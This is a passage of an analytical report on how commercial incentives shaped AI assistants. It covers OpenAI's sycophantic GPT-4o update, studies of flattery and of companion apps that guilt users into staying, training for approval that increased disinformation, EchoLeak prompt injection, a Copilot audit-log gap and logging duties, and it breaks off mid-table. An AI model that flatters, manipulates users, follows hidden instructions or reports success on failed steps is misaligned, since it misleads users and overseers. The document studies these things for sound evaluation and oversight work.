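The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but the employees described a much more specific warning than OpenAI did.

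OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although, as Fortune pointed out, its Model Spec already instructed the model not to be sycophantic. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of launch decisions. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

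OpenAI chose to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

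When the teams examined what had gone into HH, they concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's published explanation is similar but more cautious. In it, OpenAI suggests that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

There is good evidence that commercial measures affected the release. Return rates were an official measure of success, HH did well on them, and the favourable numbers outweighed the experts' doubts. The evidence about motive is weaker. The interviews support the conclusion that managers trusted numbers they had over a judgement they could not quantify, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further than the interviews support,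 summarising the investigation as showing that managers approved HH to prioritise engagement.

The rollback did not fully fix the sycophancy. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and described its responses as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go further back because the March update had made the model better at mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day therefore went back to a model that had a milder form of the same fault. HH was fully available for only a few days, so it cannot explain the mental health crises that the reporters found throughout the spring and summer.

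OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and publish the known limitations of even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised training and system prompts that steer the model away from flattery. A copy of that statement, posted as *OpenAI rolled back GPT‑4o update in ChatGPT*, includes a commitment to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, the promise that most directly addresses the incentive.

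### "Code Orange" and what followed

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI thus showed that a company can reduce sycophancy considerably when it decides to measure it.

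Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could become friendlier again. The company let customers choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

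The memo is strong evidence that staff received a growth target and a complaint about the safer model's tone together. It does not show that anyone weakened a sycophancy test to meet the target. OpenAI could have sought those users through better answers, new features or a friendlier manner without more agreement. Such a target still gives a team reason to favour whichever version brings people back, and HH had done best on that measure.

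By December Altman had escalated to a "code red". Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report of an internal memo, describes a company-wide push to improve personalisation, speed and reliability while Google's Gemini caught up. Turley said the team wanted ChatGPT to feel "more intuitive and personal". The plan also delayed work on advertising, so competition in this case led OpenAI to put the product ahead of a new source of revenue. Whether the personalisation helped users depends on what ChatGPT learned about them, since it is useful to remember that a customer uses a wheelchair but not which opinions the customer likes to hear.

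The later evidence is mixed and thinner. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reports that some users complained in 2026 that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but that a journalist's five informal tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI's favourable figures for GPT-5 come from its early use, so they cannot show how far the pressure of that autumn affected later models.

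### Do people reward flattery?

The HH story suggests that people come back to a flattering chatbot, but OpenAI changed several things at once. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of agreement in controlled experiments. They first measured how often models agree with users. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 11 models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They report that, across three sets of questions, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the Reddit posts were chosen so that the human rate was zero.

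They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

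The comparison makes the preference look somewhat clearer than it is. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, the researchers say they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable, so nobody talked to a chatbot that judged each case on its merits. Some participants may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it blamed them unfairly, not because they wanted flattery. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say that people often read neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported only an intention to return. HH's A/B test partly fills that gap, because people in it did come back more.

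Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have an even more direct reason to prolong conversations, because many of them earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user in 1,200 short chats, 200 on each of six apps, and end each with a farewell. Two people then checked whether the reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

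The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. De Freitas and colleagues think this contrast suggests that a company's aims affect its app's behaviour. That is plausible, but only one app produced none, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. A possessive goodbye could come from a character's script or from romantic fiction in a model's training data, even if no employee designed it to keep users online.

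To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
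|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest, and it was one of only two tactics that did not make readers significantly keener to quit. Grabbing and pleading did, so a company has some commercial reason to remove them but much less reason to remove the hint. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so the effect did not depend on a long relationship.

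An engagement metric would count the extra minute and a half as a success, but enjoyment was not why participants stayed. People kept talking after the hint out of curiosity, and anger prompted many of the messages they sent after the other replies. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, users repeated that they wanted to leave in about 75% and responded politely in 43%.

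*DarkBench* (2025) is an earlier attempt to turn such concerns into a standard test. It measures "dark patterns" in language models, meaning behaviour that steers users in ways that may not serve them. *DarkBench* warns that its choice and definition of these patterns may be biased, and that someone could use the test to train a more manipulative model. A company that adopts an outside benchmark still has to check whether the benchmark covers the behaviour its own product rewards.

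Those experiments examine how people respond to a given tone. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how a model learns from its audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote competing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities and picked the version it preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winners. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

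The trained models generally won more often than the originals, and in most comparisons they also misled people more. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the second method raised the model's share of wins by 7.5 percentage points and the rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation increased even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. To check the simulated audience, the researchers showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version. People chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

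Success and dishonesty did not always increase together in the experiment. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, although training barely improved its sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Two of the paper's headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. One pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The other, on elections, combines a gain by Llama with harms from Qwen. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less honest as a side effect, but it doesn't establish that each extra sale comes with a fixed loss of honesty.

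### Warmth as a benefit

Many people want a warm assistant, and a company that provides one may be serving its customers. The users who missed GPT-4o had a legitimate complaint. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research finding that AI companions reduced loneliness. When OpenAI's staff debated Replika's romantic chatbots in 2020, some argued that adults should be free to do as they wished.

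A team can keep much of this benefit by letting customers choose a friendly voice but not an assistant that endorses whatever they do. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied friendliness separately from agreement, so some participants read warm, informal criticism and others read cool, machine-like endorsement. Agreement made people feel more right and less willing to make amends, while friendliness had no significant effect on either.

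Sycophancy itself is harder to defend as the customer's choice, because people often do not recognise it. Participants in the same study described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. A customer who asks for an honest opinion and gets reassurance instead has not chosen it, unlike one who asked to be reassured.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, reports an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions and a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. People who used ChatGPT for long periods each day tended to have worse outcomes, as did those who saw it as a friend. But the trial assigned people to types of voice and conversation, not to hours of use, so loneliness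 may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Outcomes were no worse with a more engaging voice than with a neutral voice or text, which is further evidence that warmth alone is not the problem.

For vulnerable users, the possible harm is much more severe and the evidence less systematic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. Case reports cannot show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Neither figure measures harm caused by the chatbot. Mental health professionals told the reporters that the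 company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

Average use can hide harm to small groups like these. Suppose a company tests a warmer version on 100,000 people who each use it for 20 minutes a day, and 150 of them become so attached that they start using it for five hours a day. Total use rises by about 2%, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. The growth team would see a modest success, although the whole increase came from the 150 people who most needed attention.

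### A procedure for the travel assistant

The travel company should start by writing a tone standard that is as easy to test as its scope limits. For example, the assistant may say a honeymoon sounds lovely but may not call a risky connection a great choice. It should correct factual mistakes in its first reply and accept a goodbye without asking another question or hinting at an offer. The standard should also rule out needless bluntness, because an assistant that contradicts customers who are right is no more accurate than one that flatters.

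The sycophancy test can then use pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's opinion. One customer writes, "I think 35 minutes is plenty to change planes", and another writes, "I'm worried that 35 minutes is too short." Both should get the same assessment of the risk, though the wording can differ. Testers count how often the assistant's judgement changes with the customer's opinion. They can test farewells as the companion-app study did, by sending a few hundred goodbyes and counting the replies that try to keep the customer from leaving.

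The team should report the results by subject as well as overall. In a 2026 measurement that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A travel assistant might avoid sycophancy when discussing baggage rules but not when discussing honeymoon plans, in which customers are more emotionally invested.

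A test that can block a release also has to be large enough to detect a change. If the current version gives 12 sycophantic answers to 200 questions and the new one gives 18, the rate has risen from 6% to 9%, but the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions for each version, the same rates would produce 120 and 180, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The team should set the acceptable rate before anyone sees the A/B results, and someone who isn't responsible for growth should have the authority to stop the release. Experienced testers also need a way to object when the numbers look good, since at OpenAI they noticed a problem that none of the metrics showed.

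Short test questions will not reveal every problem. OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and the Stanford psychiatrists who praised GPT-5 found that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Testers should therefore run conversations of 50 or 100 messages in which a simulated customer keeps insisting on the same mistaken belief, for example that they don't need a visa, and check the assistant's answer at several points, with memory on and off. A general-purpose chatbot needs similar tests for delusions and emotional dependence, designed with clinicians. Once the product is live, the company must also look for such conversations, which OpenAI was not yet doing in early 2025.

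The company can keep tracking return rates if it also measures whether the assistant helped customers. It can ask a sample of customers after their trips whether the advice was right and whether they wish the assistant had warned them about something. It can also compare missed connections and avoidable cancellation fees between versions, and look at the heaviest users separately. These results take weeks to arrive, so a team under pressure will be tempted to decide without them. A workable compromise is to release a new tone to a small share of customers and expand it only after the first of them have finished their trips.

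## Deciding what to log and keep

The travel company needs a record of its assistant's advice to check after a trip whether the advice was good. It needs a fuller record when something goes wrong. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant cancelled the wrong hotel. The chat ends with a confirmation, but that doesn't show whether the customer was confused, the assistant misread the booking, the hotel's system failed or an update that morning was faulty.

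Before any of this happens, usually in the busy weeks before launch, the team has to choose what to record, and then decide how long to keep it.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for finding out why an agent failed. It draws on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to supervision and company practice. The framework groups causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking or misreading something). "Cognitive" describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

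In the hotel case, a badly worded system prompt would be a system factor, and an out-of-date booking page would be a contextual factor. If the customer wrote "cancel the second one" and the assistant picked the wrong booking, that would be a cognitive error. One failure can involve all three, so an investigator needs records that make it possible to tell them apart.

| Record | What it could settle in the hotel case |
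|---|---|
| Versions of the model and prompt, with settings | Whether the assistant's behaviour changed after an update |
| Customer's messages and other inputs | Whether the customer asked for a cancellation, and how clearly |
| Retrieved material | Whether the assistant read an old booking, or a page with hidden instructions |
| Tool calls and results | Which booking number it sent to the hotel, and what came back |
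| Permissions | Whether it should have been able to cancel that booking at all |
| Human approvals | Who confirmed the cancellation, and what their screen displayed |
| Errors and retries | Whether a lost connection made it send the request twice |
| Time stamps and identifiers | The order of events across the company's and the hotel's systems |

The approval record should include the text that the customer saw. An entry that reads "confirmed: yes" is nearly useless if the confirmation screen named the wrong hotel or no hotel.

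Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model. If a filter deleted a warning from the assistant's answer, the model's output would still contain it. They also want developers to log changes to each version and record a tool's state before and after the agent uses it. A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can help investigators with all three groups of causes. The trace does not always reflect what produced the answer, so they should treat it as a clue.

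A team should keep the model's original outputs, even though storing only the inputs would save space. Rerunning the model later often fails to reproduce an output, because the same model can give different answers to the same question and the developer may have retired the version involved.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify likely contributing factors from the public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had misidentified the hidden text as a user's request, or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Each explanation would require a different fix, and only Microsoft's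 internal records could show which was correct.

### Debugging logs, audit logs and monitoring

Most teams build debugging logs first. Engineers can usually edit or delete these, and often clear them out after a few days.

An audit log is meant to prove to someone outside the team what happened. It needs an entry for every consequential action, including who or what took it and under whose authority. The people who run the product should not be able to alter the log. One common technique gives each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone edits an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so the company should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside party.

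This protects only the entries that the system wrote. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes used a file's contents without recording this in the customer's audit log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could cause this deliberately but that it also happened by chance. A company investigating a departing employee could therefore have found no record of files the employee had read through Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault as a gap in the audit records' contents, which suggests that an entry could exist without naming the file.

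According to Korman, Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important", released a full fix in mid-August and told him on a call that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Microsoft said it did not issue a public vulnerability number because the fix reached customers automatically, so they had nothing to install. That reasoning is sound for records made after the fix, but not for earlier ones. A hospital that had used its log to check who opened patient files might need to repeat the check, and could not know that unless somebody told it.

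Korman is the main source for these exchanges, and Pistachio sells security products. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public incident database, also records that Microsoft did not notify customers. However, an AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the entry adds little independent support. Korman's account does not show that commercial pressure caused the fault. Microsoft had a commercial reason to stay quiet about it, since complete audit logs are part of what it sells to businesses, but Korman reports only the procedural explanation.

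Korman found the gap by accident while trying to trigger log entries for a product in development. A team can look for such gaps by comparing the log with another system's count. If the hotels' systems received 4,112 cancellations from the assistant yesterday and the audit log contains 4,097, then the log is missing 15 and an engineer should find out why.

Monitoring means that a person, or software that alerts a person, reads the records while there is still time to act. A complete audit log that nobody reads can help settle a dispute a year later, but it won't stop the same error from happening to the next customer. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead documenting a named reviewer, that person's authority to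 decide, what triggers a review, how it is escalated and what happened.

### What complete records cost

The cost of storage is usually a weak reason to discard text records, though it is the most obvious one. Suppose the travel assistant completes 10 million runs a month, where a run is one request handled from start to finish. If each run produces 200 KB of records, the total is 2 TB a month. At Amazon's US list price in September 2026, $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard storage, one month's records cost about $46 a month to store. Keeping six months of records at a time takes 12 TB and costs about $276 a month, or about $48 in an archive class that charges $0.004 per gigabyte and still allows immediate retrieval. Fees for requests, retrieval and searching are extra.

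Staff time costs much more than storage. If an engineer who costs the company $200,000 a year needs six weeks to build complete records, the work costs about $23,000, or roughly seven years of the standard storage bill. If reviewers read 1,000 runs a month, one in every 10,000, and spend three minutes on each at $60 an hour, that costs $3,000 a month, about 11 times as much as storage. The salaries and reading speeds are invented, but storage would remain the smallest item under most plausible assumptions. The six weeks of engineering before launch are probably the real constraint when a team blames storage costs for incomplete logs.

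The objection is stronger for agents that work through a browser, because their records include screenshots. A run with 100 screenshots of 500 KB each takes up 50 MB, 250 times as much as in the first example. Storing one month's records would then cost up to $11,500 a month, and a team would have good reason to compress or discard some of them.

Keeping only a random sample of runs works badly for investigations. If a company keeps 1% of runs, an incident that affects 50 runs has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of leaving no record. For a 95% chance of at least one record, the company would have to keep about 5.8% of runs, or the incident would have to affect 299 runs at the 1% rate. One record may also not be enough to explain the incident. If a customer complains about a particular conversation, there is only a 1% chance that the company kept it with 1% sampling.

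The calculation assumes that the system makes a separate random choice for each run. If it keeps or discards whole conversations and the 50 runs belong to only five conversations, the chance of having no record rises to 95%.

A random sample is still useful for estimating how often something happens, and it can reveal silent failures, which trigger no alarm. The better design keeps everything for a short period, keeps risky runs for longer and draws a random sample for people to read. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the company keeps complete logs for an initial period and can extend that period for an investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

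### Lawsuits, privacy and customers

Complete logs rarely help to sell a consumer product, and managers find the work of building them hard to measure. The logs also create a legal risk, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them. In the best-known example, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 over its use of news articles. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

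According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise or Edu versions, or API traffic under zero-retention agreements, for which OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Under the order it had to keep these chats, and it stored them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

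In October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, an agreement between OpenAI and the news publishers. It ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to store some data from April to September 2025.

The dispute over the remaining records continued. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which presents the company's side, says that the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and that courts eventually made OpenAI provide access to 20 million, after a process meant to remove personal details. The magistrate judge had pointed out that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case. Demands this large give other companies an obvious reason to keep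 fewer conversations. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, from a law firm that advises businesses, lists expansive preservation demands among the risks.

OpenAI said it resisted the order to protect users' privacy. It also had an interest in limiting the evidence against it, but the privacy argument was good, because the order overrode the choices of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The 30-day deletion rule predates the order, so the order cannot have prompted it. A fixed schedule is easier to defend than deleting records after a complaint arrives, because US companies that expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence and can be penalised for destroying it.

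Some customers pay for less retention. Willison called the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI because API customers might switch to a provider that could keep its promises to delete data. A law firm or clinic may have a professional duty not to leave confidential material with a supplier. But zero retention limits what the developer can investigate. Ezell and colleagues suggest restrictive criteria for who can have it, which could reduce misuse.

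The travel company can use a zero-retention service and still keep its own records. In that case nobody else will have a copy of the conversations, so the company can't recover anything it fails to log. Its contract should require the developer to identify the exact model version that produced each answer and to announce changes.

Other customers want more records. Businesses use audit trails to investigate leaks, satisfy regulators and support their case in court. Korman mentions that a US senator once criticized Microsoft for charging extra for audit logs. The charge shows that some buyers will pay for good records, but customers on the cheaper plan went without them. Logs can also protect the supplier. If the travel company can use its logs to prove that the customer saw the correct hotel name and confirmed the cancellation, it may not owe a refund.

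### What OpenAI did not search for

A company can keep huge numbers of conversations and still miss a problem because nobody looks for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. By November 2025 it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive alerts if their children indicated plans to hurt themselves.

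The investigation does not give a reason for the earlier omission. Security teams traditionally look for people abusing the product, as in fraud and influence operations. Growth metrics would not have prompted a search, because frequent use counted as a success. Searching private conversations for signs of mental illness is also intrusive and prone to error. Any of these could explain the omission without anyone having decided to ignore the problem.

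OpenAI knew of the general concern. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o included a section on emotional reliance, and a year later Altman wrote that the company had been "closely tracking" mental health and personal use for about a year. That tracking could have consisted of surveys and research projects, so his statement does not contradict the report that investigators were not searching conversations.

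Public data also pointed to growing emotional use of ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to climb around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

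The researchers then asked how early someone could have noticed. In their method, software first sorts the posts into themes. Each day, a statistical test compares a chosen theme's recent frequency with its past level and raises an alert once there is strong evidence of growth beyond 5%. Daily checks would normally produce many false alarms, so the researchers used a test that has at most a 10% chance of raising one, however long the monitoring runs. For posts about therapy, the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

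That date depends on choices the researchers made with hindsight. When they used themes learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, their method produced no alert, because the early version of the therapy theme described later posts poorly. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at a similar time, and few people would have found that worrying. Reddit's users are also younger, whiter and more often male than the general population.

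Growing emotional use would not have shown that the product was hurting people, either. About a fifth of the posts that concerned therapy but not companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life. But the alert would have justified a closer look, perhaps a survey or a review of conversations with users' consent. The alert itself would have cost very little and required no access to private chats.

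### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

European law will require companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems, whatever their customers want. This legal category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. An assistant that only answers booking questions would normally fall outside it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article doesn't specify most of what the records must contain, so a company could comply without keeping everything that Ezell and colleagues recommend. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input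 that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

*Article 19* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override both requirements, so a company cannot use the AI Act to justify keeping personal data indefinitely.

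These duties were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and the compliance burden was heavier than expected.

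Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems put on the market before the rules apply to them have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A company that launches an unlogged hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years by leaving the tool's design unchanged. This gives the company a small incentive to launch early and then avoid improving the tool.

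The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep data the office needs to check compliance. Orrick notes that the office supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT.

### A retention schedule for the travel assistant

A six-month retention period would be too short for many travel bookings. A couple who plan a September honeymoon in January may not discover a mistake until they arrive, after the company has deleted the conversation. The travel company should therefore start the retention period at the end of the trip. It might keep full conversations for 60 days after the customer returns, then delete the text and keep an outline of versions, tool calls, approvals, errors and times for two years. At 5 KB per run and 10 million runs a month, two years of outlines would take up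 1.2 TB and cost about $28 a month to store.

When a customer complains, the company should stop deleting any records connected with that booking. It should also stop deleting the records of other customers who may have had the same problem, because it is seldom possible to tell from a single case whether the cause was an odd request or a bad update.

Travel conversations can contain passport numbers, health conditions and religious dietary requirements. Software can mask most of these details in the copies that reviewers read, and the company can encrypt the originals and require a second person's approval to open them. Each time someone opens an original, the audit log should record who it was and why. The company should tell customers in plain language how long it keeps conversations, and that a court can order it to keep one they have deleted.

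## Designing what happens when the product fails

Good records help the travel company find out later why a cancellation failed, but they don't help the customer at the time. The customer's experience depends on how the product handles the failure, and a hurried team will build that part last, after the product works when nothing goes wrong.

### Seven ways to respond

Suppose the assistant asks a hotel's system to cancel a room and gets no reply. The team has to decide in advance what the assistant should do in this and similar situations.

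| Response | Example | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline to cancel a booking that another company sold | Tasks outside the product's limits or ability | Turning away people it could have helped |
| Ask | "Which of your two hotels do you mean?" | Unclear requests where a mistake is expensive | So many questions that customers stop reading them |
| Retry | Send the request again after ten seconds | Temporary faults, such as a lost connection | Doing the same thing twice |
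| Fall back | Show the hotel's phone number and cancellation terms | Tasks that a simpler method can partly do | Customers may not notice that they got less |
| Undo | Rebook the room it has just cancelled | Actions that someone can reverse | The room may be gone or cost more |
| Hand over | Pass the conversation to a member of staff | Costly errors and matters of judgement | Nobody is free, or nobody passes on the details |
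| Stop | Suspend all cancellations | Repeated or unexplained errors | Leaving a task half finished |

Whether an assistant should ask before acting depends mostly on how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong one of a customer's two hotel bookings to cancel. If a wrong cancellation costs $300, acting without asking has an expected cost of $15, so the assistant should ask even if the customer's annoyance at the question is valued at $1. If the assistant is equally unsure about a seat change, and the customer can reverse it with effort valued at 50 cents, the expected cost is only 2.5 cents and the assistant should act without asking. A reliable undo function therefore lets a product ask fewer questions, which is a commercial reason to build one.

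Retrying a request can be risky because a missing reply doesn't prove that the request failed. A hotel's system, for example, may have acted on it and then lost the connection. Repeating a cancellation usually does no harm, but repeating a payment charges the customer twice. Engineers normally give each request a unique reference so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates. After a few failed attempts, the assistant should try something else, because another retry will probably fail too.

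An assistant can safely stop only at certain points in a task. If it stops after cancelling a customer's old hotel booking but before making the new one, the customer is left without a room. It should book the new room first if the customer can afford to hold both briefly.

Commercial pressure discourages some of these responses more than others. Refusals and questions make some customers give up, and a handover to a person costs wages, so a product team quickly sees the effects of all three in its metrics. Retries cost almost nothing, and customers may not notice a fallback, so a team under pressure will tend to rely on those two even when a person should take over. Reporting success despite the failure costs the least in the short run.

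### Failures that look like successes

Few teams would choose to let a product fail silently. It can happen because the code treats any reply as a success, or because a language model writes a confident summary of a failed step. The usual commercial measures then give nobody a reason to look for the failure.

Two hypothetical travel assistants, A and B, each attempt 1,000 hotel changes and get 100 of them wrong. A detects and reports 80 of its failures to the customer, while B reports 10. Each reported failure costs the customer $5 in time on the phone. Each unreported failure costs $150 on average, because the customer finds out at the reception desk.

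| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
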